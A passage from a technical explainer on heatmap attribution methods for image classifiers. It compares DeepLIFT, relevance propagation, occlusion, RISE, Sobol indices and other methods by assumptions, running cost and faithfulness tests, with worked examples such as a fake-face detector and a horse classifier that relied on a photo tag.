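multiplier = (change in output) / (change in input)

As in Deep SHAP, DeepLIFT chains the multipliers back to the pixels, then multiplies each pixel's result by that pixel's difference from the baseline. For the levelled-off function, the input changes by 2 and the output by 1, so the multiplier is 1/2 and the contribution is 1, the same as with integrated gradients. DeepLIFT needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs dozens of passes.

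DeepLIFT also did well in the comparison by Herdt and colleagues. On a ResNet-50, it reached an insertion score of 0.706 (higher is better) and a deletion score of 0.044 (lower is better). Integrated gradients reached 0.683 and 0.052, the plain gradient 0.531 and 0.071, and Grad-CAM 0.684 and 0.147. But these are each method's best results across many layers and several versions of the network, except for Grad-CAM, which was tested only on the last convolutional layer of the original network. The deletion test also replaced pixels with the same grey that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients used as their baseline, which probably helped both.

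DeepLIFT and relevance propagation share a fault that gradients don't have. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that give the same output for every possible input:

- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks return 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for either network. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation give 1.5 and −0.5 for network A but 2 and −1 for network B. The maps from these two methods depend partly on a network's internal structure, so a difference between the maps of two networks doesn't prove that the networks rely on different pixels. The opening table omits values for both methods because the fake-face formula alone doesn't determine them.

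### How relevance propagation exposed the horse classifier

Relevance maps exposed the horse classifier that relied on a source tag. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a Fisher vector classifier with a neural network on the PASCAL VOC photographs. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 80.5% and 81.6%. (Average precision measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures of a class above the rest.) But their heatmaps were completely different. The Fisher vector classifier's map had a bright corner, and a closer look at that corner revealed the tag. The average heatmap over many horse pictures had the same bright corner, so the first picture was not an exception. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports that the photographs came from the website Flickr, and that neither the organisers of the PASCAL VOC challenge nor its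 participants had noticed the tags for years.

The heatmap only suggested a cause. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by cutting the tag out of horse pictures and pasting it beside a sports car. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the relevance in that corner vanished and the rest of the heatmap did not change. When they added the tag to a picture of the car on a green meadow, the classifier switched to "horse". The meadow was the same with and without the tag, so it cannot explain the switch.

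The tag cannot explain all of the classifier's success, since only about a fifth of the horse pictures had one. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of all the horse pictures by similarity and found four patterns. One centred on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, and the other two on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. They suspect that the Fisher vector classifier's design made the shortcut easy to learn, because the classifier describes several areas of the picture separately and can therefore tie a class to one corner. It also had only a small training set, whereas the neural network had already learned from the much larger ImageNet collection.

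Relevance scores are additive, so analysts can also sum them over a region. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive relevance outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. For the Fisher vector classifier, this ratio was especially high for boats and aeroplanes, which it recognised largely by water and sky. It classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

### Occlusion and RISE

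Occlusion is the simplest masking method. It covers one patch of the picture, runs the classifier and records the drop in the score:

aᵢ = S(x) − S(x with patch i covered)

The patch then slides to the next position. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a 64 by 64 pixel patch that moved 8 pixels at a time, which takes 441 runs for a 224 by 224 pixel image.

In the fake-face example, occluding the mouth lowers the score by 0.4 and occluding the jawline lowers it by 0.6. These drops equal the gradients because the score changes linearly as a single region fades. The score rarely changes linearly in a real network, and occlusion is a large enough change that it can move the input beyond a flat stretch where the gradient is zero.

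Occlusion treats a region as important only if covering that region alone lowers the score, so it misses duplicated evidence. Suppose a detector returns 1 whenever an image contains a suspicious mouth or jawline. If an image contains both, covering either one changes nothing, and both get an importance of zero. Patch size matters for a similar reason, since a small patch may leave enough of an object visible for the classifier to recognise it.

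RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides many regions at once. Petsiuk and colleagues multiply the picture by thousands of random masks and average the masks, each weighted by the class probability that its picture received:

aᵢ = (1 / (pN)) Σₖ S(x ⊙ Mₖ) Mₖᵢ

Here N is the number of masks, Mₖᵢ is the value of mask k at pixel i, and p is the probability of leaving a cell of the mask visible, usually 1/2. Each mask begins as a random grid of 7 by 7 cells. The software enlarges it with soft edges and shifts it by a random amount, so the map can be finer than the grid. Hiding single pixels at random would require far more masks, and such tiny changes can change a network's scores unpredictably.

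If we ignore the soft edges, a pixel's result is the average score over the copies where it is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. In the fake-face example, all eight copies are equally likely. The four with a visible mouth score 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the mouth gets 0.6, while the jawline gets 0.7. The background gets 0.45, the average over all eight copies, although the detector ignores it.

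Only the differences between RISE values are therefore informative, because a region that doesn't matter can still get a positive value. Subtracting 0.45 from each value leaves 0.15, 0.25 and 0. Doubling these gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0, the same weights as LIME with all copies counted equally. RISE also handles duplicated evidence better than occlusion. For the detector that needs only a mouth or a jawline, RISE gives both regions 1 and the background 0.75.

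The main fault of RISE is that its maps are noisy. Petsiuk and colleagues show maps with speckled backgrounds, which they attribute partly to the limited number of masks, and report more noise when objects vary in size. Some of the noise comes from the formula, which divides by the expected number of times a pixel was visible rather than the actual number. A pixel that happens to be visible more often gets a higher value, so the map would be mottled even if the classifier gave every masked image the same score.

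RISE used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, its deletion score was 0.108, better than LIME's 0.122, Grad-CAM's 0.123 and the sliding window's 0.142. It also had the best insertion score. The advantage over LIME is hard to interpret because LIME used only 1,000 altered copies of each image.

The maps can still help trace a mistake. When a ResNet-50 predicted both "sheep" and "cow" for a photograph of a flock, RISE attributed "sheep" to the white animals and "cow" to the only black one. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

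### Sobol indices and extremal perturbation

Sobol attribution uses random masks too, but it measures variation instead of averages. The total Sobol index of region i is the share of the variation in the score that involves this region, alone or together with others:

Tᵢ = E[Var(S | all other regions fixed)] / Var(S)

The numerator is the variance of the score as region i changes and the other regions stay fixed, averaged over all settings of those other regions. In practice the masks usually dim regions by varying degrees, but the eight copies of the face are enough to show the calculation. Their scores have a variance of 0.0875. The mouth moves the score between 0.1 and 0.3 when the jawline is hidden (a variance of 0.01) and between 0.5 and 0.9 when it is visible (a variance of 0.04). The average of these variances is 0.025, so the mouth's index is 0.025/0.0875, or 0.29. The same calculation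 gives 0.74 for the jawline and 0 for the background.

The indices add up to slightly more than 1 because the interaction between the two regions counts toward both indices. Unlike RISE, the method gives an unused region zero, apart from sampling error. However, an index cannot be negative, so a region that strongly lowers the class score looks the same as one that strongly raises it. Squaring also exaggerates differences. The jawline's index is about 2.6 times the mouth's, while its Shapley value is only 1.7 times as large. The standard estimate needs N(d + 2) runs for d regions, where N is the number of random masks in each set. For a grid of 11 by 11 cells and N = 32, that is 3,936 runs, about as many as RISE needs.

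Extremal perturbation searches for a mask instead of averaging over random ones. For a given area a, it looks for the smooth mask that covers this share of the picture and keeps the class score as high as possible:

Mₐ = argmax S(x ⊗ M), over smooth masks M with area a

Here x ⊗ M is the picture with everything outside the mask blurred. The method repeats the search for several mask areas, and the explanation is the smallest mask whose score stays above a chosen threshold. The optimiser follows gradients from the score back to the mask, so the method usually needs white-box access.

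The smallest sufficient region depends on the score threshold. For the fake-face detector, it is the mouth and jawline at a threshold of 0.9, but only the jawline at 0.5. A user may also mistake a sufficient region for the only one. If either eye alone could support the prediction, the search would keep one and leave the other blank. With no constraints on the mask, an optimiser can find patterns that raise the score without showing anything recognisable, so the method requires smooth masks.

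### Explanations that are not heatmaps

All of these methods show where in an image the evidence is, so they help little when a classifier relies on a colour or tone, as in the skin-lesion and sepia examples.

A concept-based explanation gives a number for a named property, such as "striped" or "reddish". The user collects pictures that show the property, and the software measures how the class score changes when the network's internal values move in the direction these pictures have in common. This works better for testing a suspicion about colour or texture, but it cannot reveal the influence of a property the user did not test.

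Example-based explanations return the training pictures that the network represents most similarly to the new picture, or those that most influenced the prediction. They suit cases where the fault may lie in the data, such as wrong labels or near-duplicates. For the horse classifier, they might have returned tagged photographs, but people had looked at those photographs for years without noticing the tags.

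A counterfactual explanation changes the picture, ideally as little as possible, so that the classifier labels it differently. The sports car with the pasted tag was a counterfactual made by hand. This form is best when someone wants to know what would have to be different for the label to change. The alteration has to be visible and realistic, because imperceptible noise can also change a label but would explain nothing to a person comparing the two pictures.

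## Choosing a method by assumptions, output and cost

The table compares nine of the heatmap methods. Its last column gives the number of passes through a ResNet-50 for one image and one class, at typical settings. A forward pass computes the class scores, and a backward pass computes gradients or relevance.

| Method | Access | Main assumption | Unit and sign | Do the values add up? | Do repeat runs differ? | Passes |
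|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Black-box | A weighted sum of regions imitates the classifier near the picture | Superpixel, signed | Only roughly | Yes | 1,000 forward |
| Kernel SHAP | Black-box | Averaging over all orders of adding regions shares credit fairly | Superpixel, signed | Yes | Yes | 1,000 forward |
| Partition SHAP | Black-box | Regions can join in fixed blocks | Block, signed | Yes | No | 500 forward |
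| Grad-CAM | White-box | One weight suits a whole feature map | Grid cell, positive only | No | No | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Score-CAM | White-box | The score of a masked picture measures a feature map's importance | Grid cell, positive only | No | No | 2,048 forward |
| Integrated gradients | White-box | The straight line from baseline to picture is the right path | Pixel, signed | Yes | No | 50 forward, 50 backward |
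| Relevance propagation | White-box | Each neuron can share its relevance in proportion to its inputs' contributions | Pixel, sign depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | No | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Occlusion | Black-box | Covering one patch at a time reveals the evidence | Patch, signed | No | No | 169 forward |
| RISE | Black-box | The effects of other regions average out over random masks | Pixel, positive only | No | Yes | 8,000 forward |

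A "yes" in the fifth column means the values add up to the picture's score minus the baseline's score. Most of these methods need a baseline even when their values don't add up this way. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* lists LIME, the SHAP variants, occlusion and integrated gradients among the methods whose quality depends on the choice of baseline.

### When an assumption does not fit the picture

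The assumption that covering part of an object lowers the probability of its class is reasonable for a photograph of a dog, but it can fail for a picture without a single main object. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) compares five methods on satellite and aerial images, where a class such as farmland may fill most of the frame. In one image, the network gave farmland a probability of 0.90. A black patch over part of the fields raised it to 0.99, and with most of the image black it was still 0.38. Enough farmland remained visible outside the patch, and the network had probably never seen black rectangles in training.

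LIME has the same problem. If most of its copies still show plenty of farmland, their scores hardly vary, and the linear model gives every region nearly the same weight. A quick check is to cover half the picture at random a few times. If the score barely changes, neither occlusion nor LIME can rank the regions reliably.

Relevance propagation has a different problem with classes that cover a large area, because it divides a fixed total of relevance among the pixels. In an image with both farmland and buildings, the network gave the two classes similar scores. But the farmland covered a larger area, so its relevance per pixel reached only 0.02, compared with 0.18 for the buildings. If the maps for the two classes used the same colour scale, the farmland would look like weak evidence.

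The baseline also needs more thought outside ordinary photography. Zero is the usual replacement value, but Klotz and colleagues point out that it has no physical meaning in a thermal image. They recommend Grad-CAM as a general starting point for satellite images because it is fast and scored well on several kinds of test, but they also cite a study in which it marked only one of five aeroplanes.

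### The cost on one network

If a ResNet-50 takes 5 ms for each forward pass and 10 ms for each backward pass on a 224 by 224 pixel image, and the software processes one image at a time, a method's running time is the sum of its pass times.

| Method and setting | One picture | 100,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 15 ms | 25 minutes |
| Relevance propagation | 15 ms | 25 minutes |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 0.75 s | 21 hours |
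| Occlusion, 32-pixel patch moved 16 pixels at a time | 0.85 s | 23 hours |
| Partition SHAP, 500 runs | 2.5 s | 2.9 days |
| LIME or Kernel SHAP, 1,000 copies | 5 s | 5.8 days |
| Score-CAM, 2,048 maps | 10.2 s | 12 days |
| RISE, 8,000 masks | 40 s | 46 days |

The occlusion patch fits in (224 − 32)/16 + 1 = 13 positions in each direction, so occlusion needs 13 × 13 = 169 passes. Halving both the patch size and the step raises this to 729 passes, which take 3.6 seconds. Each step of integrated gradients needs one forward and one backward pass, which together take 15 ms.

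Exact Shapley values for 50 regions are impractical to compute. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer*, the number of forward passes doubles with each added region, so 50 regions need 2⁵⁰ passes, about 1.1 quadrillion. At 5 ms each, they would take roughly 178,000 years. Exact Owen values for the same regions in a balanced hierarchy need only a few thousand passes, which would take well under a minute.

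The table covers a single class. A forward pass returns the scores for all 1,000 classes, so LIME, SHAP, occlusion and RISE can explain the runner-up class from the same passes with almost no extra computation. Grad-CAM needs another backward pass for each additional class, and integrated gradients needs another 50. For two or three classes, the time these passes add is small compared with the gap between 15 ms and 5 seconds.

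### Why measured times disagree

Published timings differ far more than this calculation suggests. Klotz and colleagues report 28.63 seconds for LIME, while *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports about a tenth of a second. *DeepFaith* introduces a network that learns to predict explanations directly, and times it against older methods.

| | Klotz and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
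|---|---|---|
| Networks | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b0 and DeiT, a vision transformer |
| Pictures | Satellite images, 120 by 120 pixels | Photographs and retinal scans |
| Graphics cards | H100 | RTX A6000 |
| Copies per picture for LIME | Not stated | 10 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.12 s | 0.004 to 0.014 s |
| Relevance propagation | 0.38 s | 0.007 to 0.018 s |
| Integrated gradients | | 0.049 to 0.111 s |
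| Occlusion | 2.04 s | 0.068 to 0.186 s |
| Kernel SHAP | | 0.063 to 0.072 s |
| LIME | 28.63 s | 0.093 to 0.146 s |
| Score-CAM | | 0.55 to 4.2 s |

The study with the slower times used the newer graphics card, the smaller network and probably smaller images, since the networks in the other study normally take 224 by 224 pixels. The difference in hardware therefore cannot explain the gap.

LIME's times are short mainly because it was run with only 10 copies. A linear model with 10 regions and an intercept has 11 unknowns, so 10 copies can't determine its weights. The same setting applies to Kernel SHAP and to the faithfulness scores that Guo and colleagues report for both methods.

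Score-CAM offers no such saving because it needs one pass per feature map. On a ResNet-50 and ordinary photographs, it took 4.2 seconds, or about 2 ms for each of 2,048 maps. At that speed, LIME with 1,000 copies would need about 2 seconds for its passes, or about half as long as Score-CAM, as calculated above, whereas the published times make it look 30 times faster.

Fixed overhead matters too when there are so few copies. Ten passes at 2 ms take 20 ms, but LIME took 137 ms on that network. Kernel SHAP took 70 ms with the same number of copies, so much of LIME's time must have gone into work outside the network, such as fitting the linear model. Differences of a few milliseconds mean little, since Grad-CAM took 10.5 ms and Grad-CAM++ took 4.5 ms, although both need one forward and one backward pass.

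The 28.63 seconds are harder to explain. The occlusion patch in that study was 50 pixels wide and moved 10 pixels at a time, which gives 64 positions on a 120-pixel image. Occlusion took 2.04 seconds, or 32 ms per position, which is slow for a small network on an H100. Even a map of random numbers, which needs no network, took 0.04 seconds. The times may therefore cover more than one class or image. Klotz and colleagues explained each class separately, and this dataset has six classes.

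Klotz and colleagues don't state how many altered copies of each picture LIME used or whether each measurement covers one picture or a batch, so LIME's time has two possible explanations. If LIME processed copies at the same speed as occlusion, its time corresponds to about 900 copies of one picture, close to the usual 1,000. The time would also fit a batch of about 36 pictures with 25 copies each, the default for *Lime* in Captum, the library they used. Captum's LIME explains each picture in a batch independently, while occlusion can cover the same patch in all of them at once.

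LIME took about 240 times as long as Grad-CAM in one study and 9 to 35 times as long in the other. These ratios depend on each study's setup. Timing one forward and one backward pass on the machine to be used, then multiplying each by the planned number of passes, gives a more reliable estimate of running time.

### Defaults, batches and slow masks

Library defaults can change the running time and the result. Captum's *KernelShap* uses 25 perturbed copies of the image by default, while the original LIME software uses 1,000. Someone who switches from the LIME software to Captum without setting this number gets a run one-fortieth as long but a much noisier explanation.

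Captum's documentation for LIME lists a Lasso penalty of 1 for the linear fit, which is too strong when the score is a probability. Lasso sets every weight to zero unless the covariance between some region's visibility and the score exceeds the penalty. Visibility is either 0 or 1 and a probability lies between 0 and 1, so their covariance can't exceed 1/4, and the map would be blank. Users can avoid this by lowering the penalty or using ordinary linear regression, as Klotz and colleagues did.

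Batches save time because a graphics card can process many copies almost as quickly as one. Captum sends one copy at a time by default, while SHAP's examples use batches of 50. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* recommends 300 to 500 runs per picture. In its timed examples, two pictures took 10 seconds with 100 runs each and inpainting for the hidden regions, and 17 seconds with 5,000 runs each and blurring. Fifty times as many runs took less than twice as long, mainly because this kind of inpainting is much slower than blurring.

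The blurred example averages under 2 ms per run. In SHAP's *Explain PyTorch MobileNetV2 using the Partition*, a smaller network is similarly fast, completing 10,000 runs in about 12 seconds. If a black-box method is too slow, it is therefore worth checking the batch size and the masking before reducing the number of copies.

LIME's running time was a much greater obstacle when the method was new. *Why Should I Trust You?* reports about ten minutes to explain each prediction of Google's Inception network. Explaining a random forest's prediction took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 perturbed copies of the input. If Inception needed the same number of copies, each took about 0.12 seconds. At 5 ms per copy, the Inception explanation would take 25 seconds.

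### A procedure for choosing

Five questions narrow the choice, and their order matters because the first can rule out whole families of methods.

1. **What access is there?** With black-box access, the options are LIME, SHAP's black-box versions, occlusion and RISE. LIME can even work with a service that returns only a label, by scoring each copy 1 if the label is the class in question and 0 otherwise. With white-box access, all nine methods are available.
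2. **Does evidence against the class matter?** If so, SHAP, LIME, occlusion and integrated gradients are suitable, as is Grad-CAM if the user keeps its negative values.
3. **How small is the detail?** If Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse, integrated gradients and relevance propagation are the alternatives with white-box access. Black-box methods need more passes for finer regions. Rashid and colleagues, for example, allowed LIME one region for every five copies, so 1,000 copies gave 200 regions.
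4. **How much time is there?** The time limit divided by the measured time per pass gives the number of passes available. If that number is too small for a method to give stable results, the user needs a cheaper method or fewer, larger regions.
5. **Must someone else get the same map?** Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, relevance propagation, occlusion and Partition SHAP repeat exactly, apart from rounding, if the settings are the same. LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE need several runs with different seeds, and five runs of LIME take 25 seconds instead of 5.

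If several methods remain, the best choice is the one whose main assumption suits the picture.

### One contested picture

Suppose the fake-face detector has flagged a photograph as fake and the person who submitted it disagrees. The map can take a few minutes to compute, but it has to be repeatable and should show evidence both for and against the photograph being fake.

With so much time, an analyst can compute exact Shapley values if there are few regions. They could outline 12 regions by hand, such as the eyes, mouth, jawline, hair and background. Trying every combination takes 2¹² = 4,096 passes, or about 20 seconds. Sixteen regions take five and a half minutes, and 20 take almost an hour and a half. The values are signed and add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for the image and for the baseline. Because there is no random sampling, another analyst with the same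 regions and baseline will get the same numbers. A second run with a different baseline shows how much the ranking depends on that choice.

Hand-drawn regions can hide a small cue that the analyst did not think of. Integrated gradients can show whether the evidence is concentrated in one small part of a large region, as can occlusion with a small patch if the analyst has only black-box access. The analyst can then split that region and repeat the calculation.

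### A batch of 100,000 pictures

People usually explain a large batch to find patterns, such as a spurious cue that affects hundreds of pictures. No single map has to be very detailed, so Grad-CAM is the obvious choice with white-box access. It takes 25 minutes for 100,000 pictures, while LIME takes almost six days. Storing the 7 by 7 grids instead of the enlarged heatmaps reduces the data from 5 billion numbers to 4.9 million and makes it easier to group similar maps. Someone can then run a slower method on a few examples from each group, such as LIME, which takes 25 minutes for 300 pictures.

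With only black-box access, explaining a random sample is more sensible. Partition SHAP takes about 42 minutes to explain 1,000 pictures with 500 runs each, and a cue that affects 1% of the batch would appear in about ten of them. ShapBPT may allow a larger sample, since Rashid and colleagues found that 100 runs per picture were enough for it to outscore most of the other methods they tested.

A network trained to predict explanations is faster still, but takes a long time to prepare. DeepFaith takes 3.1 ms to explain DeiT's classification of a photograph, compared with 13.8 ms for Grad-CAM. To train it, Guo and colleagues first ran 14 explanation methods on 20,000 pictures. At their measured speeds, this takes about 24 hours on one GPU, mostly for Score-CAM, and they still had to score the maps and train the network. DeepFaith would have to explain about 8 million pictures before the time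 it saved over Grad-CAM made up for those 24 hours. The trained network also doesn't use the classifier when it explains a new picture, so its maps would not reflect later changes to the classifier.

Testing the explanations takes additional computing time. Klotz and colleagues measured 13.26 seconds for a test that removes regions step by step, about 110 times as long as Grad-CAM itself. For a batch of this size, only a sample can be tested this way.

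### A live camera

A camera that delivers 30 frames per second leaves 33 ms to process each frame. The classifier already runs a forward pass on every frame, so Grad-CAM adds only the 10 ms backward pass and fits easily. Relevance propagation takes about as long and gives finer detail. The other methods in the table are too slow to run on every frame at typical settings.

Maps for video should also stay steady when the picture barely changes. Klotz and colleagues added slight noise to images and scored how steady the maps remained, with higher scores for steadier maps. Across three image collections, Grad-CAM scored between 0.96 and 0.99, relevance propagation 0.99, occlusion between 0.43 and 0.81, and LIME between 0.05 and 0.56. LIME maps would therefore tend to flicker even if the computer were fast enough.

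With black-box access, occlusion can explain one frame per second. At 5 ms per pass, the classifier's own 30 passes take 150 ms of each second and the 169 passes for occlusion take 845 ms, which leaves 5 ms. The map would appear about a second late. Larger patches or batches would free up more time.

A live Grad-CAM display should use the same colour scale for every frame. Scaling each frame separately, as is usual, would make a frame with hardly any evidence look as bright as one with strong evidence.

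## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

A heatmap can look convincing and still have little to do with how the classifier works. Users can test for this, in order of increasing effort, by repeating the explanation, randomising the network's weights, deleting the highlighted regions, or trying the method on images where the correct explanation is known. Failing any of these tests makes a heatmap suspect, but passing one doesn't prove it is faithful.

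### Repeating the explanation

The simplest test is to explain the same prediction again with a new random seed and compute the rank correlation between the two maps. For methods without random sampling, the user can change a setting instead, such as the baseline for integrated gradients or the layer for Grad-CAM. If the top regions change, the ranking depends on the seed or setting as well as on the classifier.

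Another test is to retrain the network and compare the new explanations with the old ones. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) did this with six networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures, using 1,367 pictures rated by 25 people. They kept each network's pretrained layers fixed and trained a small network on top of them ten times, with different starting weights and splits of the data. They then compared the ten explanation maps for each picture.

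| Network | Grad-CAM, correlation between runs | Grad-CAM, overlap of the top 5% | LIME, correlation between runs | Authenticity beyond quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

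Overlap here is the area that both maps highlight, divided by the area that either map highlights. The last column is the correlation between predicted and rated authenticity after removing the effect of rated picture quality.

Four of the networks gave almost identical Grad-CAM maps from run to run, partly because the ten versions of each network shared all their convolutional layers. Retraining those layers as well could produce much more variation. DenseNet161's maps varied most, although its predictions were about as consistent between runs as ResNet152's.

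The two VGG networks had very stable maps but predicted almost nothing about authenticity beyond picture quality. A stable map is therefore no evidence that the network has learned the intended property, or that the map is faithful to the network. An edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes, returns the same map every time without using the classifier.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the output of an edge detector closely resembles some published heatmaps. They proposed destroying what the network has learned and checking whether the heatmap changes, as it should if it depends on that learning. An edge detector would fail this test because its output doesn't depend on the network.

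The test starts with a map from the trained network. The user replaces the learned weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the last layer to the first, and after each layer computes a new map and compares it with the original. Adebayo and colleagues did this on photographs, pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. They measured similarity in several ways, including rank correlation with and without the signs of the values.

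Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as more of the network was randomized, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same. Guided backpropagation, which supplies the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM, modifies the plain gradient by discarding negative values at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The shape of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions. When they included the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The shape remains because the method always assigns zero to pixels that match the baseline's colour. With a black baseline, a white digit on a black background therefore leaves its outline in the map of any network, trained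 or not.

A second version of the test randomises the labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, which taught the networks nothing that applies to new pictures. The maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a digit. An analyst judging by eye alone could also have accepted the maps from integrated gradients.

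All the methods they describe use gradients. A user can run the same weight-randomisation test on LIME or SHAP, but needs access to the model's weights.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that a map should change when the network does, but they object to ranking methods by how much it changes. SSIM, a common similarity measure, depends on how the values in matching patches of two maps vary together. Pure noise doesn't vary with the values in another map, so a method that returned random numbers would get nearly the best possible score. Plain gradients are noisy, so they do better on this test for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

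Binder and colleagues also show that a randomised network keeps part of its old behaviour. If the early layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, no later layer can respond to it, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong responses also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of inputs to a neuron has values at least ten times as large as those of a second group of the same size. According to their theorem, with random weights, the chance that both groups raise the neuron's output and the weaker one raises it more is at most about 3%. In a ResNet, skip connections carry values around a randomised layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones, and the relevance map hardly changed.

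Perturbation tests and randomisation tests can contradict each other. Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-ranked patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Blurring the patches ranked highest by guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation lowered the class probability much faster than blurring those ranked highest by plain gradients or integrated gradients, although the first group of methods had done worse on the randomisation test. The researchers recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check.

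Whether a method fails the test may depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation passed the test as well as the plain gradient did. In an ordinary photograph with one main object, a trained and a random network may both respond mostly to that object, so their maps look alike.

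### Deleting and inserting regions

Randomisation tests can show that a map depends on the network, but not that it marks the right regions. The deletion and insertion tests check how the map ranks regions by importance. The deletion test hides regions one step at a time, starting with the most important, and the insertion test restores them in the same order. Each test records the class score after every step and measures the area under the resulting curve. A good ranking gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

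With grey filling, the fake-face detector's score starts at 0.9, then falls to 0.3 after deleting the jawline and 0.1 after also deleting the mouth. It stays at 0.1 after deleting the background. The average scores over the three steps are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, so the area under the curve is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.30.

| Order of regions | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
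| Jawline, mouth, background | 0.30 | 0.633 |
| Mouth, jawline, background | 0.367 | 0.567 |
| Background, mouth, jawline | 0.633 | 0.30 |

The deletion test uses only the order in which a method ranks the regions. LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, RISE and Sobol indices all rank the jawline first and the background last, so they all score 0.30, even though the values they assign to the mouth range from 0.29 to 0.6. A good deletion score therefore doesn't show whether one region matters twice as much as another.

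The deletion score also depends on the baseline. With the blurred baseline from the SHAP example, the best order gives model scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and the area rises from 0.30 to 0.517. The ranking is as good as before, but the model gives the blurred picture a higher score than it gave the earlier baseline. Deletion scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same baseline.

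A more serious problem, shared with LIME and occlusion, is that the altered pictures look unnatural. The score may drop because the classifier lost its evidence or because it reacted to a strange grey patch. The score can even rise, as it did when Klotz and colleagues put a black patch on farmland. Blurring or inpainting reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Sara Hooker and others proposed a different method, Remove and Retrain (ROAR). *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes it as retraining the model with and without the features that an explanation ranks highest. The retrained network has seen pictures with missing regions, so unfamiliarity with such pictures no longer explains a drop in accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed features carried information that the rest of the picture could not replace.

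However, retraining produces a different network. Suppose the mouth and the jawline each reveal a fake, and the original detector uses only the jawline. A detector retrained on pictures without the jawline can learn to use the mouth and be just as accurate. The test would then suggest that the jawline was unimportant, although the original detector relied on it. ROAR is better suited to comparing methods over a whole dataset than to checking one map. It is also slow, since comparing five methods at four levels of removal takes 20 training runs. Someone who can only query a finished classifier cannot use it at all.

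### Pictures with a known answer

The most direct test uses pictures for which the tester already knows what the classifier relies on. The tester can arrange this by designing the network, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did when they built one that cannot use the lower part of the picture, or by controlling what the pictures contain.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created 50 species of artificial birds for *FunnyBirds*. Each species combines five parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. The collection has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, with varied backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. The software that draws the birds can redraw any bird without its beak.

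The training images include birds with missing parts, so test images with parts removed resemble the training data. If several species share the remaining parts, the network learns to assign those species equal probability. Training this way avoids the main flaw of the deletion test without requiring a new network for every explanation.

To check whether a map assigns each part the right importance, Hesse and colleagues remove the parts one at a time and record how far the class logit falls. They then compute the rank correlation between these drops and the sums of the map's values over each part. Other tests check whether the highlighted parts are enough to keep the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether maps for two classes highlight the parts that belong to each.

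One study tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Among the methods run on all three of a VGG-16, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, integrated gradients did best on average. LIME was about as good at finding the relevant parts but poor at showing how much each one mattered, a task on which every method did relatively badly. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss parts, perhaps because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. The ranking of the methods also changed between networks, so a result for VGG-16 may not hold for a ResNet-50.

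The "known answer" in this test depends on defining a part's importance as the effect of removing that part alone. This is the same measurement as occlusion, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the network processes each part separately. It misses duplicated evidence, so a method that correctly credited two interchangeable parts would get a poor score. Success on this test is a reasonable minimum requirement, but the birds are much simpler than photographs, so it doesn't guarantee success on an X-ray.

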